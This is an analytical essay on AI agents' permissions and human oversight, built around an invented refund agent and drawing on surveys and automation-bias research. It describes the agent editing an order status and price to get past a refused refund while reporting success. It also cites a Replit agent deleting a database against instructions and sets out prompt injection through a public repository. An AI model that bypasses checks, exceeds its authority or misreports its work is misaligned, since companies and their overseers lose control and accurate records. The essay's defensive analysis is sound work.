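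### What the "tool" description leaves untested

In this experiment, the "tool" description never led to detectably worse checking than the "AI employee" description, and in one subgroup it led to better checking. This counts against the simplest version of the claim about misframing, which is that people oversee an AI agent less when they think of it as ordinary software. The result doesn't support relabeling agents from "tools" to "employees" to make managers more careful, and doing so might make checking worse.

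But "tool" in this experiment meant something different from a script. The description presented a generative AI product that the manager had just started using, and most managers know that such products make mistakes. More importantly, the manager had used it personally. Someone who drafts a budget with a tool has their own name on the result and a good reason to read it. The appliance company's refund script runs in the background under a service account, and the manager may not think about it for months. The "tool" description may have helped because it reminded managers that the work was theirs, and a description such as "automated refund process" could have the opposite effect.

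The task was also much easier than overseeing an agent, because the documents were finished and every error was on the page. Wiles and colleagues introduce their study with an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which can request missing paperwork and schedule routine invoices for payment by itself, but needs a manager's approval before any money leaves. Someone overseeing Heath Ledger has to decide which accounts it can use and notice if it schedules the wrong invoice. ALEX-3 only wrote drafts, and no manager in the experiment set its permissions, approved an action while it worked, or read a log of what it had done.

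In the question closest to permissions, the researchers asked managers how much authority an assistant like the one in the exercise should have, from full autonomy to no use at all. With the "tool" description, about 43% recommended letting it make at least some decisions without a person. The "AI employee" description raised this by about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while the human description raised it by 23. Managers were clearly more willing to give authority to a person than to AI, but the experiment doesn't show that calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made a difference. Recommending a policy in a questionnaire is also easier than giving a real agent the right to edit order records.

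A more direct test would give every manager the same refund agent and the same records of its work. Some managers would be told that it is an automated workflow, and others would be told that it is an autonomous system that chooses its own steps. They would then pick an account for it, decide which actions need approval, and choose how many of its past cases to read. Those cases could include the kettle order with the altered status. Asking the managers about a refused refund before they make these choices would show whether the description had changed their expectations.

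### Beliefs and the willingness to delegate

In *Delegating to AI*, a June 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied how 199 startup founders decide what work to hand to AI. According to Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, their results suggest that adopting AI depends as much on a manager's willingness to delegate as on beliefs about what the AI can do.

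People who agree about an agent's abilities can still differ in what they will let it do. Suppose two managers at the appliance company both expect the agent to handle 90% of complaints correctly. One lets it pay refunds, and the other keeps refunds with a clerk because an angry customer should be able to talk to a person. If both learn that the true figure is 95%, each may become a little more willing to delegate, but they will still differ because their disagreement wasn't about the agent's abilities. Correcting managers' beliefs about an agent would therefore probably change some of their decisions about access but not others.

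Evidence from founders may not carry over to managers. A founder can often decide alone what to delegate, while a manager in a large company may have to follow someone else's procedures. Colaiacovo and Koning also studied beliefs about how well AI performs, and a person can be right about its performance and still misjudge what kind of system it is. A manager who correctly expects the refund agent to settle 90% of complaints may not know that it settles some by editing the order.

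## How the category shapes an agent's permissions

The refund agent could change the kettle's status to "returned" only because its account allowed it to. Someone at the appliance company chose that account before the agent handled any complaints, and the choice may have depended on what kind of program they thought would use it. Access granted in advance like this is called an agent's standing permissions.

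### How a program gets access

A program that wants another system to do something usually goes through four steps:

1. It gives an identity, such as the account name "refund-service".
2. It presents a credential, such as a password, key or token, to show that it may use that account.
3. The system looks up the account's role, which is a list of permissions. Each permission pairs an operation with a resource, such as "change" with "order status".
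4. The system compares the request with the list and either carries it out or refuses.

The last step doesn't depend on the reason for the request. If the account is allowed to change an order's status, the system will accept the change whether the agent makes it because the warehouse has received a kettle or because it is trying to get past a refusal.

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a static key doesn't identify its holder, so any person or program that has the key can use it. If the refund agent takes over the script's key, the order system can't distinguish the agent from the script.

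### The same account used by a script and an agent

Suppose each order record has 40 fields, and the script's service account can read all 40, change all 40, and send payments, which makes 81 permissions. The script's code uses two of them, one to read the status and one to send a payment. A script can do only what its code specifies and its account permits, so the other 79 permissions go unused.

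An agent has no fixed code to limit its actions, so it can do anything its credentials and tools allow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this the agent's "effective authority". If the company gives the agent a general tool for editing orders, the number of possible actions rises from 2 to 81, although nobody has changed the account. A narrower tool would reduce the number again, as long as the agent can't run its own commands or find the key in a configuration file.

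Unused permissions are a risk even with a script, because a thief who steals the key gets all 81 permissions. Companies have tolerated this risk for years. Parkinson and colleagues cite a cloud study in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store code, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. They note that excess access persists because the people and programs that hold it rarely use most of it.

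Agents are more likely than simple automation to use access they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than the task required over 30% of the time.

The paper's main example is a coding assistant that uses its owner's GitHub token. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. An older type of token gives it about 40, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository the owner can access. An attacker can exploit this access by hiding instructions in a public repository that lead the agent to publish its owner's private code. A token limited to reading the one repository would prevent the attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing its next task, fixing a failed build.

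The attack works because the agent has three things at once: text from a stranger, private data, and a way to send that data out. A script can safely have all three if its code never uses the text to determine where the data goes. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta that an agent should not have all three in one session. The refund agent breaks this rule by design, since it reads customers' messages, sees their addresses, and can send money. A manager who reviewed its permissions one at a time would probably miss the problem, because each is reasonable for a refund desk.

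Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with little access and draws on a limited budget to get more. The amount deducted is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the three risky properties that the session has or would have with the added access. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system never grants access that would give a session all three. They have not yet tested whether agents can do useful work under this system.

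### How a $500 limit disappears

*To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service clerk who may refund up to $500. The system blocks anything larger and sends it to someone else for approval. An agent working through a shared back-end service account might not be subject to that limit, so it could issue a $5,000 credit in a single step.

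The refund limit disappears because the company attached it to the clerk's role, which the agent doesn't use. At the appliance company, nobody would have put a limit on the service account, because the script's code already limited refunds. A customer who demanded $5,000 for a kettle would have received the listed price or nothing.

The company's new agent still pays refunds through the old rule. If that rule reads the price from the order record, the agent can bypass this safeguard by changing the price before it requests the refund, just as it changed the status.

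Telang and colleagues, one of whom founded a company that sells a platform for governing agents, recommend giving the agent the clerk's limit. This would prevent the single $5,000 credit, but it wouldn't make the agent as safe as the clerk. Suppose a clerk handles 40 complaints a day and pays at most one refund on each, for a daily maximum of 40 × $500 = $20,000. An agent that handles 1,000 complaints a day could pay out $500,000 under the same rule. It could also send one customer ten refunds of $500, which a clerk would expect to be fired for. The company would therefore also need limits per customer and per day.

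Writing "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions is a much weaker control than making the agent unable to issue larger refunds. Telang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a developer told a coding agent from the company Replit not to change anything. The agent still had the ability to delete a production database, and it did so despite the instruction.

### Borrowing an account from a program or a person

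A company that has no account type for agents can treat an agent as ordinary software and put it on a shared service account, or treat it as an extension of an employee and let it use that person's login.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents run under service accounts inherit the worst features of those accounts, which often have long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent makes these problems worse because it chooses its actions based on inputs the developer never saw and can delegate work to other agents. Sharing an account also makes the log less useful, because an entry that reads "refund-service changed status" doesn't show whether a script, an agent or some other program made the change.

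With a clerk's login, the agent would still have the $500 refund limit, but it could also read the clerk's email and open any other file the clerk can. The log would show the clerk's name beside the agent's change to the kettle order. NIST warns that this makes it hard to prove who did what. If the agent used a manager's login, it might also get a higher refund limit.

Companies give both scripts and employees broad access, but for different reasons. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody could change a person's permissions for every task, so enterprises settled for broad roles. They can also rely to some extent on employees' judgment and their wish to keep their jobs. A clerk who can open any customer's record may still have no reason to look up a neighbor's address. An agent doesn't follow fixed code as a script does,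 and it isn't restrained by the fear of being fired as a clerk is.

Giving the agent its own account fixes the log, but the account can still have more permissions than the agent needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits how much authority an agent receives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a token that names the person the agent is acting for, the task, the permitted tools and actions, a budget, and an expiry time. For the kettle complaint, the token might give the agent ten minutes to read that order and refund up to the 40 euros the customer paid. If the agent tried to change the order's status, the order system would reject the request.

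### What companies report

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on which accounts agents use. The Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It sells identity and access software for agents, so it had an interest in finding problems, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

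| Identity an agent uses when it acts | Share of organizations | What it treats the agent as |
|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | Software |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% | Software |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% | A separate kind of actor |
| A human user's identity | 31% | An extension of a person |
| Unsure | 12% | Unknown |

These figures add up to 174%, so many organizations evidently use more than one approach. The third column is my interpretation, and it gives little indication of whether the access is too broad. A careful company could give a workload identity, which identifies a running program, very few permissions. The 43% of organizations that use shared service accounts are closer to the appliance company's situation.

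The report's summary also states that 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from those of humans. This figure includes every organization that did not answer "very clearly", so some may be able to tell the difference fairly well. Baron (2026), the report's lead author, also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it.

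When asked how they usually determine an agent's access, 25% of respondents chose predefined rules or automation logic, 23% chose the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% chose the agent's own permissions. Using predefined rules or automation logic seems closest to treating an agent as a script, but that answer could also describe careful rules written for a particular agent.

In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that teams in their organization describe agents inconsistently, which fits Orlikowski and Gash's account of groups with different frames. Baron also found that 64% said their policies explicitly distinguish agents from human users, but a company with such a policy could still treat its agents exactly like scripts.

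Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, found that nearly half of organizations were managing agents with access models designed for humans. For agents, 44% used or planned to use static keys, and 43% usernames and passwords. Companies seem to reuse the access methods they already have, whether those were built for people or for programs.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a much lower figure for shared accounts, from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. Only 3% said that their agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. But another 32.2% required unique identities without consistently enforcing the rule, and some of their agents presumably share accounts too. Respondents also seem to have been limited to one answer about company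 policy, while those in the Alliance's survey could give several about practice. I wouldn't treat either 3% or 43% as a reliable estimate of how common shared accounts are.

The leaders in Mascellino's article were also more confident than their practices seem to justify. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege, and 34.2% checked an agent's authorization when it acted.

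### Guidance from six cyber agencies

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* includes an invented example in which an organization has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output.

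An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to exploit the agent's access, changing contracts and approving payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access tricks a program with more access into acting for them.

Checking permissions once might have been enough for a script, because the code reviewed at deployment would still be running a year later. But an agent may do something new whenever it reads a new message, so the agencies want systems to check its authority at every request. In another of their examples, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions stored at startup, and an attacker uses that agent to reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

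The agencies write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organizations should manage them within their existing security frameworks. They also warn that controls designed for humans don't always work for agents. A company can follow both pieces of advice by keeping a general rule and dropping the assumptions it used to make when applying it. For example, least privilege makes sense for any account, but a company can't assume that an agent will hesitate before doing something strange, as it might assume of a person.

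"IT system" is also a broad category, which by Chi's reasoning misleads less. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and requiring temporary credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, so they clearly don't treat agents as scripts. For now, they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably excludes an agent that can send money and edit any order.

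The guidance doesn't show that misunderstanding agents leads organizations to give them too much access. In the procurement example, the organization wants to avoid friction, and it might have made the same choice even if it had understood the agent perfectly.

### Old habits as a rival explanation

In NIST's post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo make this rival explanation explicit, arguing that companies are repeating old security mistakes because they want quick results from AI. People share their passwords with agents because it is an easy way to give the agents access. A long-lived key is often the fastest way to start a trial, and overly broad roles were a problem long before agents.

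Fisher and Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* draws on public comments on a concept paper they wrote with Booth and Roberts, which received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026). In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how AI agents differ from other software agents. NIST's cybersecurity center is still inviting comments on the project, which it now calls *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI" for "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

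If old habits fully explain an agent's broad access, we can't infer from that access how its manager classifies it. A company that leaves 79 unused permissions on a script's account will probably be careless with its agents too, however it classifies them.

Much evidence supports this view. Excessive access was common before agents were. In Baron's survey, 23% of respondents estimated that setting up proper access for a typical agent takes one to three days of engineering work, and 20% estimated four to ten. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions can become "pragmatic shortcuts" when the work takes several days. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before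 Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit, which found that only 43% of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

Many security staff also seem to know about the problem. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Those respondents probably don't consider the extra access harmless. But the managers who request the access may understand agents less well, and the survey didn't include them as a separate group.

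Some companies may give agents broad access because they don't know what the agents will need. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He said organizations plan to restrict an agent's access once they understand it better, but rarely do. A manager who waits to see what an agent needs correctly understands that it isn't a script, but may still leave it with 81 permissions.

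An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that people are reluctant to set firm rules for agents even when doing so is easy. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. If they had trusted the agent to behave like a script, they would probably have chosen "allow" more often. But these were ordinary users in a simulation, and a manager who sets up a company account may not have an "ask" option.

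Companies got used to broad service accounts partly because scripts left most of the access unused. A manager who reuses such an account for an agent may be in a hurry, but may also assume that the agent, like a script, won't use the extra access. Convenience then explains why the agent got the account, and the mistaken assumption helps explain why nobody restricted its access after launch.

### How to tell the explanations apart

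The experiment proposed earlier, in which managers choose an account for the same refund agent after reading different descriptions of it, could distinguish between these explanations if it also varied how much work it takes to restrict access. Half of the managers given each description would read that a narrow account takes four days to set up, and the other half would read that both the narrow account and the one with 81 permissions are ready to use.

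If managers grant broad access because it is convenient, most should choose the narrow account when one is already set up, however the agent is described. If the category matters, managers who think the agent follows fixed steps should choose the broad account more often, even when the narrow one takes no extra effort. The experiment should also let managers say that they don't know which permissions the agent needs, so that their uncertainty isn't mistaken for evidence of either explanation.

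For more realistic evidence, a researcher could use company records to compare access requests before and after a company introduces software that makes narrow accounts quick to create. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that such software is feasible because an agent's task arrives as text, so the software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. If managers kept asking for broad accounts, convenience would be a poor explanation. If they asked for narrower ones only after seeing an agent use a permission they had forgotten, a mistaken expectation about what the agent would do would be a more likely explanation, although fear of another incident could also explain the change.

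The result would affect what companies should do. Training managers to understand agents won't help much if the obstacle is four days of engineering work, and a quicker form won't help a manager who sees no reason to fill it in. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists the task of documenting how organizations handle agent permissions, including their workarounds and the gap between policy and practice.

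## Automation bias and complacency in human-factors experiments

When an agent has more access than it needs, the company depends on people to notice misuse. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades measuring how well people monitor automated systems, often in simulated cockpits. They describe complacency as checking an automated system less when it has seemed reliable. A related effect, automation bias, is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to miss a problem the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence.

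Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, the manager at the appliance company sees an empty error log and never compares the refunds with the stock in the warehouse. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though better information is available. For example, a clerk approves a 55-euro refund proposed by the agent while the receipt for 40 euros is open on the same screen.

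Complacency can easily explain the manager's mistake, since people who stop checking tend to miss errors. The clerk's mistake is harder to explain this way, because the clerk may have looked at the receipt and approved the refund anyway. In that case, more frequent checks wouldn't help.

### Monitoring a machine that rarely fails

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

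After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when participants had only the engine to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. People can evidently monitor a machine with constant reliability if they have nothing else to do, at least for the length of an experiment. A clerk who has to monitor the refund agent while answering the phone is in the harder situation.

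Later work found a similar pattern for automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agent that makes occasional visible errors may therefore keep its supervisors more alert than one that works smoothly for months before it fails.

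### Simulated flight with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of error in a 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

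Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

When the aid was silent, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (65%). Of the 39 students in the analysis, one followed none of the wrong directives and nine followed all six.

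Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

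A company might accept that trade if all mistakes were equally harmful. The simulation counted every event equally, but a refund agent may get thousands of small payments right and then mistakenly send one customer $5,000. The harm from automation bias therefore depends on which errors people miss as well as how many.

Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews. Adding a second crew member had no detectable effect on either kind of error, even though both people had instructions to monitor the instruments. This result is a reason for caution about the second reviews that managers requested in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. However, the crews were students in a laboratory, and the co-pilots also had to work on 75 multiplication problems.

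### Limited attention and fading skills

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both effects come largely from how people divide their attention. When someone has several tasks and the automated one keeps going well, checking it rarely reveals anything, so they spend more time on the tasks that need their attention. Usually nothing bad follows, which encourages them to check even less.

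The account fits the 1993 result that people monitored well when they had only one task. It can also explain the clerk with the receipt, because Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish looking at information from paying attention to it. The clerk may look at "40 euros" without comparing it with the agent's proposal.

Checking less is sometimes the right choice. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a person should be called complacent only if they monitor less than an optimal observer would. Suppose a clerk can check either the refund agent, which makes one mistake in every 1,000 cases, or a new supplier's invoices, which contain one mistake in every 20 invoices. If the mistakes cost about the same, the clerk should spend most of the time on the invoices and will then miss some of the agent's mistakes. A researcher therefore can't establish complacency from missed errors alone, without knowing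 how often the person should have checked.

People also get worse at tasks they rarely do, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Automation Bias*, she argued that automation tends to remove the tasks that keep operators skilled and vigilant, leaving them to supervise while their skills degrade. Better automation makes this worse, because people get less practice and the problems that still reach them tend to be the difficult ones.

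Before the appliance company had an agent, its clerks might have judged several complaints about broken kettles a week. After a year with the agent, they may see only the ones it couldn't settle. A clerk hired during that year may never have decided an ordinary refund alone, so they may have little sense of what a suspicious one looks like. Telling them to be more vigilant won't give them that experience.

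### How many errors get through

The number of errors that escape review depends on three quantities:

uncaught errors = actions × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Take an invented case in which the refund agent performs 400 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which makes four errors. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they miss 20%:

400 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.8 uncaught errors a day

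If they catch only 40%, they miss 60%:

400 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 2.4 uncaught errors a day

Over 250 working days, that is 200 errors in the first case and 600 in the second, with exactly the same agent.

Now suppose the company switches to a better model that makes a third as many errors. If the reviewers relax because they so rarely find anything, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, they will miss about as many errors as before (400 × 0.0033 × 0.60 ≈ 0.8). With any smaller decline in checking, the company would still be better off. In Skitka's experiment, too, the aid's benefits outweighed the errors it caused.

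Reviewers who check only some of the actions miss far more errors. If they read one in ten at random and catch 80% of the errors in what they read, they catch 8% of all errors and miss about 3.7 of the four. A company could estimate its reviewers' actual catch rate by planting known errors among the cases they review. It would need to include errors that look like successes, such as a kettle marked "returned" that never came back, because a rate based only on obvious errors would be too high.

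### People working with language models

The older experiments used aids that signaled an event or recommended which button to press. A language model can also generate an explanation of its recommendation and arguments for it. In a randomized trial from June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how 44 doctors in Pakistan handled faulty advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

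In one experiment, doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the model's unaltered recommendations and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the whole loss came from the three cases with altered advice, accuracy on those fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. Many doctors evidently resisted the errors or never read them.

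The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that faulty advice made doctors perform worse than they would have on their own. Some of the gap may be due to good advice helping the other group. Skitka's experiment avoided this problem for errors of omission by including students who had no aid.

An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found a much larger drop. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with a correct suggestion to 19.8% with a wrong one. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The smaller drop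 among very experienced radiologists fits Bainbridge's concern about what happens when people lose practice.

Feedback may matter even more than experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an advisor, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed a language model to argue for an assigned answer. In the early conversations, this answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

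When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, so talking to a model that was always wrong did not by itself teach people to distrust it. People relied heavily on the advice from the start, and they relied on it less only once they had evidence of errors.

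Few workplaces give feedback this quickly, and a clerk who approves a wrong refund may never hear about it. However, Jones and colleagues had told their model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so an agent that makes an honest mistake may be easier to doubt than theirs.

People with AI advice may also stop admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. Participants with advice answered incorrectly more often and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy led them to consult the AI less and to say "I don't know" somewhat more, but still far less often than people without AI. At a refund desk, this would mean that fewer doubtful cases reach someone who knows more.

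In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people did a task closer to checking an agent's records: they verified figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the experiment, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with more favorable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort supports the rival explanation, convenience, since a person can know that a figure is wrong and still prefer the quicker option. The result for attitudes is harder to interpret because people who like AI may differ from others in many ways.

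### Studies that found little or no bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine that did recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the AI's answer may have been a sensible way to save time.

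Among the studies that found bias, the review also found that the bias was weaker in those that used experts on realistic tasks. This suggests that some laboratory results overstate the bias that occurs at work, although faulty advice still affected the doctors and radiologists described above, who were also experts. The comparison is also rough because studies of experts are often small and can miss a real effect.

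People can also trust automation too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. They rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A company whose staff trust an agent too little would gain little from telling them to be more sceptical of it.

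### Whether "automation" makes a system seem more reliable

Most of these experiments vary how well a system performs or whether people have it at all, but not what people think it is. They are relevant to the claim about misframing only if thinking of an agent as simple automation makes people check it less. The most obvious way it could do so is by making the agent seem more reliable.

Kahn and colleagues described each recommendation as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. To vary the source's apparent reliability, they also said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through them. Whether the source was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets, who changed their answer in 6.5% of cases with the AI and 6.1% with the human. The description of testing mattered more, as cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the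 source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. In the matched public sample, neither description had a statistically significant effect.

A manager who calls the refund agent "automation" might therefore check it as carefully as one who calls it something else, provided both have heard the same things about its testing. But both managers at the appliance company know that the agent is software and disagree about whether it follows fixed steps, which is a different distinction from "AI algorithm" versus "human analyst." The aircraft task also lasted minutes, so it couldn't show who would still be checking after six months.

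Jones and colleagues did find that participants followed language-model advisors more often than human advisors (83% versus 65% of the time). The AI label alone may not explain this gap, because the model and the human advisors wrote their own arguments, and the model's arguments may have been better.

In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues measured expectations more directly, in experiments where students searched images for a target with help from an automated or a human aid. The students reported favoring the automated aid, but when making decisions they were more likely to disregard it than the human one. The researchers explained this with a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines make almost no errors, so that each visible error counts heavily against them. By that account, someone who thinks of an AI agent as a script would trust it highly at first but lose confidence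 quickly after seeing it fail.

Even a clear effect on perceived reliability might not determine how much people check. Skitka's students underestimated their aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. The evidence on individual differences is also confusing. In her table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), as one would expect if trust leads to errors. In the text, she concludes the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

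The table shows a stronger link with responsibility. Students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map also followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Still, the result suggests another way that classing an agent as simple automation could reduce checking. A manager might know that the refund agent makes mistakes and still assume that catching them is the system's job, as it was when a script either paid the listed price or did nothing. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, though, the "AI employee" description moved responsibility away from managers.

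The experiment proposed earlier, in which managers oversee the same refund agent under different descriptions, should therefore also record how often they expect the agent to fail and whose job they think it is to notice. Only some of the managers should learn about its errors. If a visible failure quickly destroys trust in automation, treating the agent as a script is likely to do the most damage when errors are hard to see, as with the kettle refund, which the agent reports as a success.

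## How people approve and monitor agents in practice

A person could oversee the refund agent's handling of the kettle complaint by limiting what it may do before it starts, approving or refusing single actions as it works, watching it and interrupting, or checking the result afterwards. The appliance company did most of this for the old script with little effort. A programmer read the code once, an alert went off if the server stopped, and a bookkeeper glanced at the error log and compared a few refunds with the order records. The agent could pass all of these checks even if it marked a kettle as "returned" when the kettle was in a landfill.

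Most evidence on how people supervise agents at work comes from software developers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API. Developers understand software better than most managers do and can usually undo an agent's changes, so staff at a refund desk may supervise their agent less well.

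In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, yet 62.6% had doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least 35.6% said both. The two answers can be consistent, as with one respondent who reported understanding the technical setup but still sometimes doubting the agent's claims. Most respondents evidently don't expect agents to report their failures reliably. If they check agents too little, it is probably not mainly because they believe agents behave like scripts.

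### Limits set in advance

A script usually needs only one approval before launch, and many organizations run their approvals this way. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials about how their agencies govern digital projects. Project teams consulted the data protection or security unit in response to particular events, such as a new project, a new kind of data, an added feature, or a move to the next stage of deployment. Once a project was approved, the agencies generally didn't treat oversight as ongoing.

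The refund agent could start changing order statuses even if nobody adds a feature and it works with the same records as before. The officials may fully understand this, but their agencies mostly governed AI through structures built for older digital projects, because no law required anything more specific and many staff were already overworked.

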